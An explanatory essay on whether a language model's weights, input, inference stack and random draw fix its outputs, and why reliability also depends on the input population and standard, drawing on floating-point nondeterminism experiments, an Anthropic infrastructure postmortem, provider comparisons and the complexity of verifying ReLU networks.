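# What fixes an AI model's behaviour, and what its weights can tell us about its reliability

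## Two claims about a model's weights

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When a user types a question, the program produces an answer a few characters at a time by repeating one long calculation. The calculation uses a very large collection of numbers, called the model's weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them step by step until the program's output on a large amount of example text is close to the examples. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. A company can keep them secret or publish them for download.

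The supposition conflates a claim about what makes a model produce its outputs with a claim about what a person can learn by studying its weights. Someone can accept the first and doubt the second. Separating the parts of the calculation helps show why.

### From weights to an output

Current language models are neural networks, which consist of simple units joined in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international group of experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. If a unit receives 2 and 3 over connections with weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2. A unit that replaces negative sums with zero would then pass on zero. If the second weight were +1 instead, it would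 pass on 4. A large model repeats this operation across billions of weights.

In a language model, software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model transforms these lists in turn, and the model then outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. A sampling routine picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats on the longer text. Engineers call this use of a finished model inference, to distinguish it from training.

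The input is all the text that the model receives on one occasion, including any earlier conversation or attached document. The inference stack is everything else involved apart from the weights: the code, the precision of stored numbers, the hardware, the batching of several users' requests into one calculation, the sampling settings, and the prompt template (fixed text that the developer puts around the user's words). The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, names several parts of the stack that make outputs vary. These include the "temperature" setting, which deliberately makes the choice of token more or less random, and small, unintended differences in how hardware rounds numbers.

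An AI product usually contains more than one set of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers also keep training models after release. A claim about "the weights" therefore has to identify a particular set, which a product name may not do.

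Write θ for the weights, x for the input, s for the inference stack and r for the random draw that the sampling routine uses. The output y is then

y = f(θ, x, s, r)

where f stands for the calculation as a whole. With all four in place, there is one definite output. If r varies from run to run, the other three still settle how probable each output is. A model's behaviour is the complete table of these outputs, or of their probabilities, with an entry for every possible input on a stated stack. Nobody could write such a table out for a language model, but θ and s settle every entry in it.

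### Why reliability needs more than behaviour

The table contains no verdict on whether the outputs are any good. A judgement of reliability needs a standard that outputs have to meet, and it needs a population of inputs on which they have to meet it. Let c be the standard, with c(x, y) = 1 if y is an acceptable response to x and 0 if it is not. Let D be the population, meaning a list of possible inputs together with how often each one turns up. Reliability is then

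R(θ, s, D, c) = Pr( c(x, y) = 1 )

for an x that comes from a random draw on D and a y that comes from f.

This extends a long-standing definition in machine learning. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, defines the accuracy of a spam filter as the probability that it correctly labels an email drawn at random from some distribution. Many questions put to a language model have no single right answer, so the standard c takes the place of the correct label.

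Suppose a model answers 99% of English questions correctly and 80% of Welsh ones. An operator puts it on a help line where 95% of questions are in English and the rest are in Welsh. The model answers 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 98.05% of them correctly. A second operator runs the same weights on the same stack, but its questions divide evenly between the two languages, so the figure is 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 89.5%. Callers to the second help line get 10.5 wrong answers per hundred instead of 1.95, more than five times as many.

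If w is the share of questions in Welsh, reliability is 0.99 − 0.19w. An operator who needs at least 95% can use the model only if no more than about 21% of the questions are in Welsh. No study of θ would reveal w, because w depends on who rings the help line. Reliability also depends on the standard used to judge the answers. Suppose that one in ten of the correct English answers names no source. If the standard also requires a source, English reliability falls from 99% to 89.1%, even though the model produces exactly the same text.

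Weights can therefore fix a model's behaviour without fixing its reliability, because reliability also depends on D and c, which are facts outside the weights. The population can also change while the weights stay the same. Grote and colleagues mention the virus that causes COVID-19, which mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. A diagnostic model that relied on those symptoms would have become less accurate. Grote and colleagues also note that deploying a model can itself change the population, as when a financial model influences the market whose prices it predicts.

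The weights and the stack fix how the model performs on each input, and hence its reliability *profile*, a rule that returns a reliability figure once someone supplies a population D and a standard c. In the example they fix the 99% and the 80%, so reliability must lie between those figures for any mixture of the two kinds of question. If the model did equally well on every input, its reliability would be the same for every population. The difference between a profile and a figure matters in practice because an operator deciding whether to install the model needs the figure.

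With general-purpose models, D is often hard to specify. Grote and colleagues ask how anyone could estimate performance precisely when the scope of application has no clear bounds, and a model that both drafts letters and checks tax returns does seem to have no single population. It is probably sensible to state reliability separately for each use, because saying only that a model "is reliable" leaves out the two things that would give the claim a definite truth value.

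### The claims, and the question of history

The *determination claim* is that the weights, the input and the inference stack together fix the model's behaviour.

The *accessibility claim* is that inspecting the weights can reveal whether that behaviour is reliable.

Published statements of the determination claim differ in strength. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, defines a model weight as a trained number that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 survey, says the weights play "an important part" in determining an output. Researchers have made stronger claims. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) writes that the weights of a network, together with its architecture (how its units connect), "fully specify its behavior". *On the Limits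 of Hierarchically Embedded Logic in Classical Neural Networks* (2025) states that "once you know the wiring and weights, the net can't do anything else."

The two claims are compatible because they hold different things constant. The weights only help to determine an output, since the input and the stack also affect it. The blunt version describes an abstract network in which each input produces a single pattern of activity, so questions about hardware and sampling do not arise. The determination claim includes the stack because those questions apply to a deployed model.

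The accessibility claim depends on what counts as inspection and who is doing it. Inspection means studying the weights and the internal computations they produce. Someone who runs the model on a thousand questions and marks the answers has used the weights without inspecting them, though they may learn a good deal about the model's reliability. A being with unlimited powers of calculation could work out the whole table of behaviour from θ and s. Actual inspectors are limited reasoners, who cannot work out everything that follows from the information they hold. The accessibility claim is interesting only if it is about limited reasoners who also know the population and the standard.

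Neither claim follows from the other. The rules of chess fix whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. Conversely, someone who cuts open a die and finds lead under one face learns which way it tends to fall, even though the lead does not fix the result of any single throw.

Neither claim refers to the model's training history either. That history includes the data and objectives, the order of training, the random seeds (the numbers that start off its random choices), any earlier models it was built from, and the decisions people made along the way. None of this is an argument of f. If two laboratories arrived at exactly the same θ by different routes, their models would behave identically on the same stack. Yet an operator who hears that a model's training data contained almost no Welsh seems to learn something relevant to the second help line, even with the weights already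 on disk. Training history might still add nothing once the weights are fixed, if the weights "screen off" the history, meaning that learning the history changes no probability for someone who knows the weights. Whether a limited reasoner can be in that position is a separate question.

### Two faulty inferences

The first mistake is to conclude that we can read a model's behaviour off its weights because the weights determine it. Atkinson asks why, if weights fully specify behaviour and neural networks can learn almost any function, we don't train one network to take in another's weights and return an interpretation. He calls the project perhaps naive and then tries it on small cases. In one of them, the networks to be read had only 5,000 weights each and had learned one of two simple patterns in strings of the letters a and b. The reading network could tell the two apart, but it needed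 more than 100,000 example networks to do so well. A general-purpose language model has billions of weights, and nobody could prepare 100,000 variants of it with known interpretations. Reading weights was also difficult for a far more capable reader. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recovered real structure from the printed weights of small image networks but misread what several of them had learned to recognise.

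Better tools may narrow that gap, but the inference has a second fault that no tool can fix, because reliability depends partly on facts outside the weights. Someone who could read θ perfectly and also knew the stack would be able to work out the 99% and the 80%, but would still need to know who calls the help line to judge how reliable the model is there.

Grote and colleagues discuss an image classifier that shows the fault even though inspection went well. The classifier had to tell wolves from huskies, and researchers found that it treated snow in the background as a sign of a wolf. Grote and colleagues count it as unreliable because it relied on the wrong feature. For most purposes they are right, but their verdict assumes that users will sometimes submit a husky in snow or a wolf on grass. The same classifier would do well on a collection in which wolves always appeared in snow and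 huskies never did. Inspection revealed the rule the classifier used, but judging whether that rule is reliable also requires knowing what images users will submit.

The second, opposite mistake is to conclude that something besides the weights is at work because we cannot read the model's behaviour off them. Havlík comes close to this, although he first grants the determination claim, writing that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic and only appears indeterministic. He argues that nobody can derive the abilities of the whole from the activity of single units, and he describes such abilities as emergent phenomena that "constitute a new order of existence" with special laws of its own. Few would disagree if "new order" means that a description in terms of abilities is more useful than one in terms of units. But if it means that the abilities are in some way independent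 of the weights, the difficulty of deriving them does not support the claim, because that difficulty is a fact about the people who attempt the derivation.

The same mistake affects a smaller point in his paper. Havlík holds that one cannot determine in advance whether a network will recognise the next picture of a cat, because it has no explicit rules to check. But one can find out mechanically by running the network on the picture. People lack only a shortcut that would settle the matter for a whole class of pictures at once. He also cites a finding that changing a single weight by about one part in ten billion can matter as much as randomising all the weights again. That finding concerns weights at the start of training, so it bears on how hard it is to predict which θ a training run will produce, not on whether a finished θ, with its input and stack, fixes what follows.

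To show that something else also influences a model's outputs, someone would need to hold θ, x, s and r the same and obtain a different y. Users who notice that a familiar model has begun to answer differently have observed a change, and they may well be right that something other than the weights has changed, such as the prompt template. A researcher who merely finds the weights unintelligible has not observed any change in the model's outputs.

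### Determinism and predictability

Philosophers have dealt with the same two confusions on a larger scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the view that, given the way things are at one time, the way they go thereafter is fixed as a matter of natural law. Predictability concerns whether someone could say beforehand how they will go. Laplace joined the two in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902, first published in French in 1814). He imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that could analyse all these data. Such an intellect would be certain of everything, in the future as well as the past.

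Laplace wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intellect, although readers have often taken the passage as a promise that science will one day predict everything. He also knew an older form of the second faulty inference. When people could not see how an event was connected with the rest of nature, they attributed it to a purpose if it recurred regularly and to chance if it did not. He regarded both explanations as expressions of ignorance. The comet of 1456 spread terror through Europe as a sign of heaven's anger, though it was following the same laws then as it did later. Halley recognised that it returned regularly, and Clairaut calculated that it would next pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759, which observation bore out.

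The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for human beings and other finite agents, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". A deterministic system can be unpredictable because tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones, as in the weather. A system can also be highly predictable in some respects without being deterministic, and language models provide an example. Developers can forecast one broad feature of a model, its average error at the end of training, before its final weights exist. They do this with scaling laws, which relate that error to the model's size, its data and the computing power used to train it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these laws have held across many orders of magnitude.

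Someone inspecting a model is in one respect closer to Laplace's intellect than a physicist is. A weather forecaster never has the exact state of the atmosphere, so there are always small measurement errors that can grow. Someone with the weights and the full stack has every number exactly, and knows the rules of the calculation because engineers wrote them. They lack only the power of analysis that Laplace granted his intellect. A computer can supply this for a single input by running the model, but it can run only a sample of a whole population of inputs. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* finds that although neural networks are "in principle fully specified", predictions about them typically apply only within closely related settings.

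## What fixes a model's outputs

If the determination claim is right, a model that runs twice with the same weights, input, stack and random draw must produce the same output. Yet a developer can send a model the same question twice and get different answers, even at temperature 0, where the sampling routine always takes the most probable token without a random draw. The weights and the question are the same for both requests, so if the claim is right, something in the stack must have changed. Varying one factor at a time should show what it was.

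### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which the machine rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1008, which it rounds to 1010. The total therefore depends on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a short program that shuffles eight numbers 10,000 times and adds them up in each order. The exact sum is zero, but the program produces 102 different totals.

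Every unit in a language model performs such additions when it sums its weighted inputs. Many models also run at low precision to save memory and time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three common formats. BF16 keeps 7 binary digits of a number's fractional part, so it stores 1.00012 as exactly 1. FP16 keeps 10 digits and FP32 keeps 23.

Rounding harms repeatability only because the machine doesn't always add in the same order. Thinking Machines rejects a common explanation for this, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that a graphics processor (GPU) works on many parts of a sum at once and combines them in an order that varies with the timing. A GPU that multiplies the same two large grids of numbers 1,000 times returns exactly the same result every time. Some operations do add partial results in order of arrival, but a language model normally uses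 none of them when it generates text.

According to Thinking Machines, the main cause is the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A GPU has many cores that work in parallel, and with a large batch each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel (the small program that carries out one operation on the chip) splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds the subtotals at the end. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The user cannot see the batch, and its size depends on how many other people are using the service.

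In some models, the contents of the batch also affect the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of the network's specialised parts. Those parts have limited capacity, so other users' tokens can affect which parts a given token passes through.

Most of these differences are far too small to change a word, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature 0 the two runs therefore chose different words. Each run then calculated its next token from text that included its chosen word, so the outputs could continue to diverge even without further rounding differences.

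### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines tested its explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It sent the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

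Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The weights, prompt and temperature were the same in both halves of the experiment, so the kernels account for the whole difference. This is good evidence about the cause, but the experiment used only one prompt and one model, so it provides little evidence about how often texts diverge in general.

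The repair slows the service down. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the new kernels. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speeding up either version.

### Precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues ran four open models on mathematics and programming problems at temperature 0, in 12 runtime configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the configurations. The table gives their results, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems.

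| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, so near ties have more chances to occur. For the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model on AIME'24, answer length also varied across configurations, with an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens.

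AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.33 points and the spread of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, more than 90% of the same model's answers in BF16 diverged at some point between configurations, but its accuracy varied by only about one point. Changing the stack can apparently alter nearly every text a model writes with little effect on its reliability, since two differently worded solutions can both be correct.

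Higher precision reduces the problem, but 2.2% of the MATH500 answers still diverged in FP32. FP32 also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. They deliberately changed the hardware and batch size instead of waiting for the order of addition to change by itself, so their measurements do not depend on their explanation of the cause.

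### Three faults at Anthropic

A bug in the stack can do more damage than rounding. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributed the problems to three infrastructure faults and said that it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

One fault was that, from 5 August, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming option with much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic shared work among its servers raised the proportion, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing also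 tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as before, so some people received poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Another fault corrupted the output directly, beginning on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so the answer to an English question might include a few Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

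The remaining fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. To save time, Anthropic's code used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results and drop the most probable token. This happened only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic, believing it had solved the underlying problem, removed the workaround. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic does not say what share of requests the corrupted output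 or the compiler bug affected.

This is a company's account of its own failures, and outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic does not say whether the long-input servers ran the same weights as the ordinary ones, so the misrouting is weaker evidence about the stack than the other two faults. The compiler bug is the clearest case, because engineers isolated it in a short program that gave wrong results on the TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor. Inspecting Claude's weights would not have revealed that bug or the stray Thai characters. Anthropic's own tests also failed to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

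### The same open weights from different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run them and sell access. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 such providers on one Chinese platform in the last quarter of 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The providers differed in speed, error handling, how they implemented the programming interface, and the longest input they accepted. The input limit can affect answers directly, because one provider may cut off the end of a document that another accepts in full. Li and colleagues, whose employer runs the service that took the measurements, did not compare the quality of the answers.

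*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared the text itself. In the summer of 2024, it sampled text from 31 endpoints at nine providers, where each endpoint was one provider's access point for one model. It compared these samples with text generated from the weights that Meta had published for four Llama models. At 11 endpoints, the provider's text differed from the reference text by a statistically significant amount. Text from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference text as text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model from a different company. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any change that would alter outputs. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

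These results are two years old. The test examines only text, so it cannot show why an endpoint failed. One possible reason is quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. Under the definitions used here, the precision of stored numbers is part of the stack, so a quantized copy counts as the same weights on a different stack. It could also be called a different set of weights, and either definition works if people choose it before they compare outputs. Further training by the provider would change the weights under either definition.

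Karvonen and colleagues came closer to identifying the causes in November 2025, when they sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to five public services for Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how far each returned token was from the one their own 16-bit copy of the model would have produced. Groq's output stayed close to that copy. SiliconFlow's resembled the output of an 8-bit copy, which is what the company advertised. Output from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the 16-bit copy. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which put older standing instructions before the user's words. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference, though they did not test it separately.

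Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a more practical example. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls, which are requests to an outside program in a fixed format, with no formatting errors. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that when an engineer loaded one published version of the weights into vLLM, a widely used inference program, tool calling was "broken". Moonshot now tests other companies' services. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes one test that uses long mathematical answers, because short tests miss some faults in quantization and in the cache of earlier results that a model keeps while it writes. The programmer Simon Willison complained in 2025 that open models tend to arrive as "an opaque set of model weights plus loose instructions". He added that even knowing the level of quantization may not be enough to predict how well a hosted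 model performs.

### Random draws and unseen inputs

Most services run at a temperature above 0, and then some variation is intended. The random draw enters only after the model has calculated the probabilities. For the token at position t,

p(t) = g(θ, x, earlier tokens, s)

y(t) = h(p(t), s, r(t))

where g stands for the calculation of probabilities and h for the choice. If p(t) gives one token 70% and another 30%, a hundred runs will contain about seventy of the first and thirty of the second, although the probabilities have not changed at all. That kind of variation is no evidence against the determination claim. The draw itself usually comes from a random seed, so anyone with the seed can repeat it. When Karvonen and colleagues gave two separate runs the same seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Rounding accounts for most of the rest.

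The stack can also change the probabilities themselves. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) kept a prompt fixed on a single GPU and changed only the other prompts in its batch, 50 times. They repeated this with four models and four types of chip. The gap between the highest and lowest value was under 0.01% for about 90% of the probabilities they tracked, and reached 5% for about 1% of them. Almost all the large changes were in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

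The reason lies in the last step of the calculation, which turns a score for each token into a probability. With only two candidate tokens, whose scores are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

If rounding widens the gap between the scores by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, but one of 99% rises only to about 99.1%. Rounding therefore makes little difference when the model strongly favours one token. When several tokens have similar probabilities, a user who receives two different answers cannot tell whether the random draw or the batch caused the difference.

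Memory, retrieved documents and tool results also make answers vary, but they are part of the input. A chatbot with a memory feature stores notes about a user and inserts them into the text that the model receives. If two people type the same question, the model may therefore receive different inputs and answer differently, without any change in its weights or any random draw. With a search tool, the model writes a query, and the software runs it and adds the results to the text before the model continues. If the search engine returns a new page on Tuesday, Tuesday's answer may differ from Monday's even though the weights and stack are the same.

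In an AI agent, a model takes a long series of actions through tools. The determination claim applies to each call to the model, given all the text in its input at that point. The weights and the user's instruction alone do not fix the whole episode, because websites, files and other people supply part of the input along the way. Someone who wants to replay an episode needs a record of what each tool returned.

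### Is the claim true by definition?

The determination claim may now look impossible to refute. When identical requests produced different texts, its defender added the batch to the stack, and when outputs differed between providers, they pointed to the template. If "stack" means whatever else affects the output, the claim is only that outputs depend on everything they depend on, and no experiment could count against it.

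The objection succeeds against anyone who lists the factors after seeing the results, but writing the list first avoids it. Karvonen and colleagues do something close to this to let customers check a commercial provider. The customer starts from a specification of the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed, then reruns the calculation on trusted equipment and checks whether the provider's tokens match the result. Once the list is fixed, the determination claim predicts that any two runs that agree on every item will produce the same output down to the last bit, so a single mismatch refutes the claim for that list.

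A list that names the weights, the prompt, a temperature of 0, the software and the type of chip can still fail to fix the output if it leaves out the batch. Holding these conditions constant, Thinking Machines obtained 80 different texts with ordinary kernels, but only one text in 1,000 trials with kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. Either adding the batch to the list or using the second kind of kernel solves the problem. Adding the batch works because a server that receives exactly the same requests from all its users gives exactly the same outputs.

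Language models can generate text without operations that add numbers in order of arrival. If they relied on such operations, the output would depend on which core happened to finish first. Nobody could write that into a specification, so no practical list would be good enough. The definition of "stack" does not guarantee that models can avoid these operations; this is a fact about engineering.

The claim also has content because a finished list leaves out the user's identity, the date and the model's training history. If the claim is true, these can affect the outputs only through items on the list.

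Two honest providers with different chips would normally fail a test of bit-for-bit agreement. Karvonen and colleagues therefore use a tolerance. They measure how much the output varies across setups they regard as acceptable, and they flag a provider only if it deviates more than that. Setting the tolerance involves judgement. With one Qwen model, a reputable alternative inference program deviated about as much as a deliberate cut in the precision of the model's cache, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that it is up to the user whether to accept such differences. A tolerance is suitable for policing commercial services, but it reintroduces some of the discretion that made the determination claim look empty, so the claim itself should be tested by bit-for-bit agreement.

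Unless a chip malfunctions, each operation in a model's calculation returns the same result when it receives the same numbers in the same order, and so does a chain of these operations of any length. This is the reason to expect repeatable outputs for every input, since a thousand identical answers to one prompt test only that prompt.

On hardware that works as designed, a model's weights θ, its input x and the stack s it runs on fix the probability of every possible next token exactly, and with the random draw r they fix the output exactly. The input includes everything that reaches the model, including stored memories, retrieved documents and tool results. The stack must be specified before any test, and it consists of the code and its version, the numerical precision, the type and number of chips, the sampling settings, the prompt template, and either the whole batch or kernels whose results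 do not depend on it. If the stack specifies neither the batch nor such kernels, θ, x and s fix the probabilities only approximately, and a near tie between two tokens can lead to two different texts.

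## Having the weights and knowing what they do

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but "access" to a model can refer to several different abilities, most of which require far more than the downloaded file.

### Five kinds of access

A very small model makes the differences easy to see. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 networks to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks are transformers, the type behind current language models, but with only one layer. On average they answer 99.92% of inputs correctly. Someone could have access to one of them in any of these senses:

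- *Holding* it means having the file of weights.
- *Running* it means being able to give it chosen inputs and see the outputs.
- *Predicting* it means saying what it will output without carrying out its calculation.
- *Proving* something about it means establishing a statement that covers all its inputs, such as that it answers at least 95% of them correctly.
- *Understanding* it means knowing why it behaves as it does, in terms of its parts and what each contributes.

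A person can have a large model's weights but be unable to run it, because they lack the memory to load them or the code that connects them. Most people who can run a language model cannot predict its answer to a new question without asking it. The small network is easy to predict. Anyone who has watched it for a while will guess that 17, 4, 60 and 22 produce 60, and such guesses will nearly always be right, but they prove nothing about inputs nobody has tried. A computer can prove exactly how accurate the network is by running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs and counting the correct answers, but this does not explain how the network produces them.

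These abilities don't always build on one another. Customers of a commercial service run models without holding their weights, and researchers may understand a network's main mechanism without being able to prove anything useful about it. The accessibility claim is about what someone can predict, prove or understand by studying the weights.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science met a similar problem with computer simulations, which scientists rely on although nobody can check all the steps. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". A process can therefore be opaque to one person but not to another, or opaque to someone this year but not next.

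Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, interpret the relevant elements as the steps that justify the result. They point out that a person can fail to know these steps either because they have no access to them or because they cannot survey them, meaning check them all in the time available. The steps of an open language model are accessible, because a program can save every intermediate number, but there are too many for a person to survey. In a model with 8 billion weights, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes about 16 billion operations. Someone who did one operation a second without a break would need about 500 years to produce a single token. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) applies Humphreys's idea to language models and notes that at present neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an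 output in real time.

Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Durán and Formanek take "impossible" to refer to the limits of human time, space and mental capacity. Following a language model's arithmetic by hand is impossible in this sense, and no tool will change that. Better knowledge or tools can remove other kinds of opacity. Durán and Formanek give the example of a programmer who knows how a computer's basic circuits work and writes a machine-code program that displays "hello world". This programmer can justify every step without having to recheck the circuit that adds two binary digits each time the program uses it.

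Julian Newman goes further in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, blaming the opacity of simulations on poor software engineering instead of human limits. He recommends well-organised, modular software, but this remedy is hard to apply to a trained network because no engineer divided the weights into modules. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, including some in machine learning, does not come from human limits at all. Complexity theory, discussed below, suggests one possible source, since it identifies problems that are hard for computers as well as people.

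Essential opacity does not refute the accessibility claim. It means that nobody can follow every step of the calculation, but judging whether the result is reliable may not require that, just as the programmer does not need to recheck the adding circuit. Durán and Formanek themselves look outside the calculation for reasons to trust its result, which a later section considers.

### Counting the inputs

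A model with 20 inputs, each of which is either 0 or 1, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible cases. A computer that runs a thousand a second can check them all in under 18 minutes. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has

100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰

possible forms. A billion billion computers, each running a billion billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe, would by now have checked fewer than 10⁵⁴ of them. Even the small network that picks the largest number soon reaches the limit. Each extra number in the input multiplies the cases by 64, and Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could feasibly check every case.

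This argument rules out checking cases one by one, but not other kinds of proof. As Durán and Formanek observe, mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many numbers, such as that every composite number has a prime factorisation, without trying them all. Similar proofs are possible for parts of a network. Suppose a unit replaces negative sums with zero, all the weights on its incoming connections are negative, and the numbers it receives are never below zero. The signs of the weights are then enough to show that the unit outputs zero for all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. How useful such proofs are depends on how much structure of this kind a network has and how hard it is to find.

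### The worst case for verification

Formal verification means trying to prove that a system has a stated property for every input in some range. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied it for networks of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. They asked whether any input that satisfies one set of linear constraints (for example, that each input value lies between 0 and 1) produces an output that satisfies another set. If the output constraints describe a fault, finding such an input shows that the fault can occur, and proving that none exists shows that the network is free of it throughout the range.

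Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed "yes" by running the network on the offending input and looking at the output. But finding the answer is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every case of any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

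The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle there is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find values for A, B, C and the other variables that satisfy the whole list. For each condition, Katz and colleagues build a small piece of network that calculates

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

where each q is 1 if that part of the condition holds and 0 if it does not. If no part holds, y = 1 − 1 = 0. If two parts hold, y = 1 − max(0, −1) = 1. The output unit adds up the y values, so with n conditions it can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies them all. A few further units deal with inputs that lie between 0 and 1. Anyone with a fast method of verifying every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

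A single input is enough to prove that a network has a fault, but computer scientists generally expect that some faultless networks have no comparably short proof that they are faultless.

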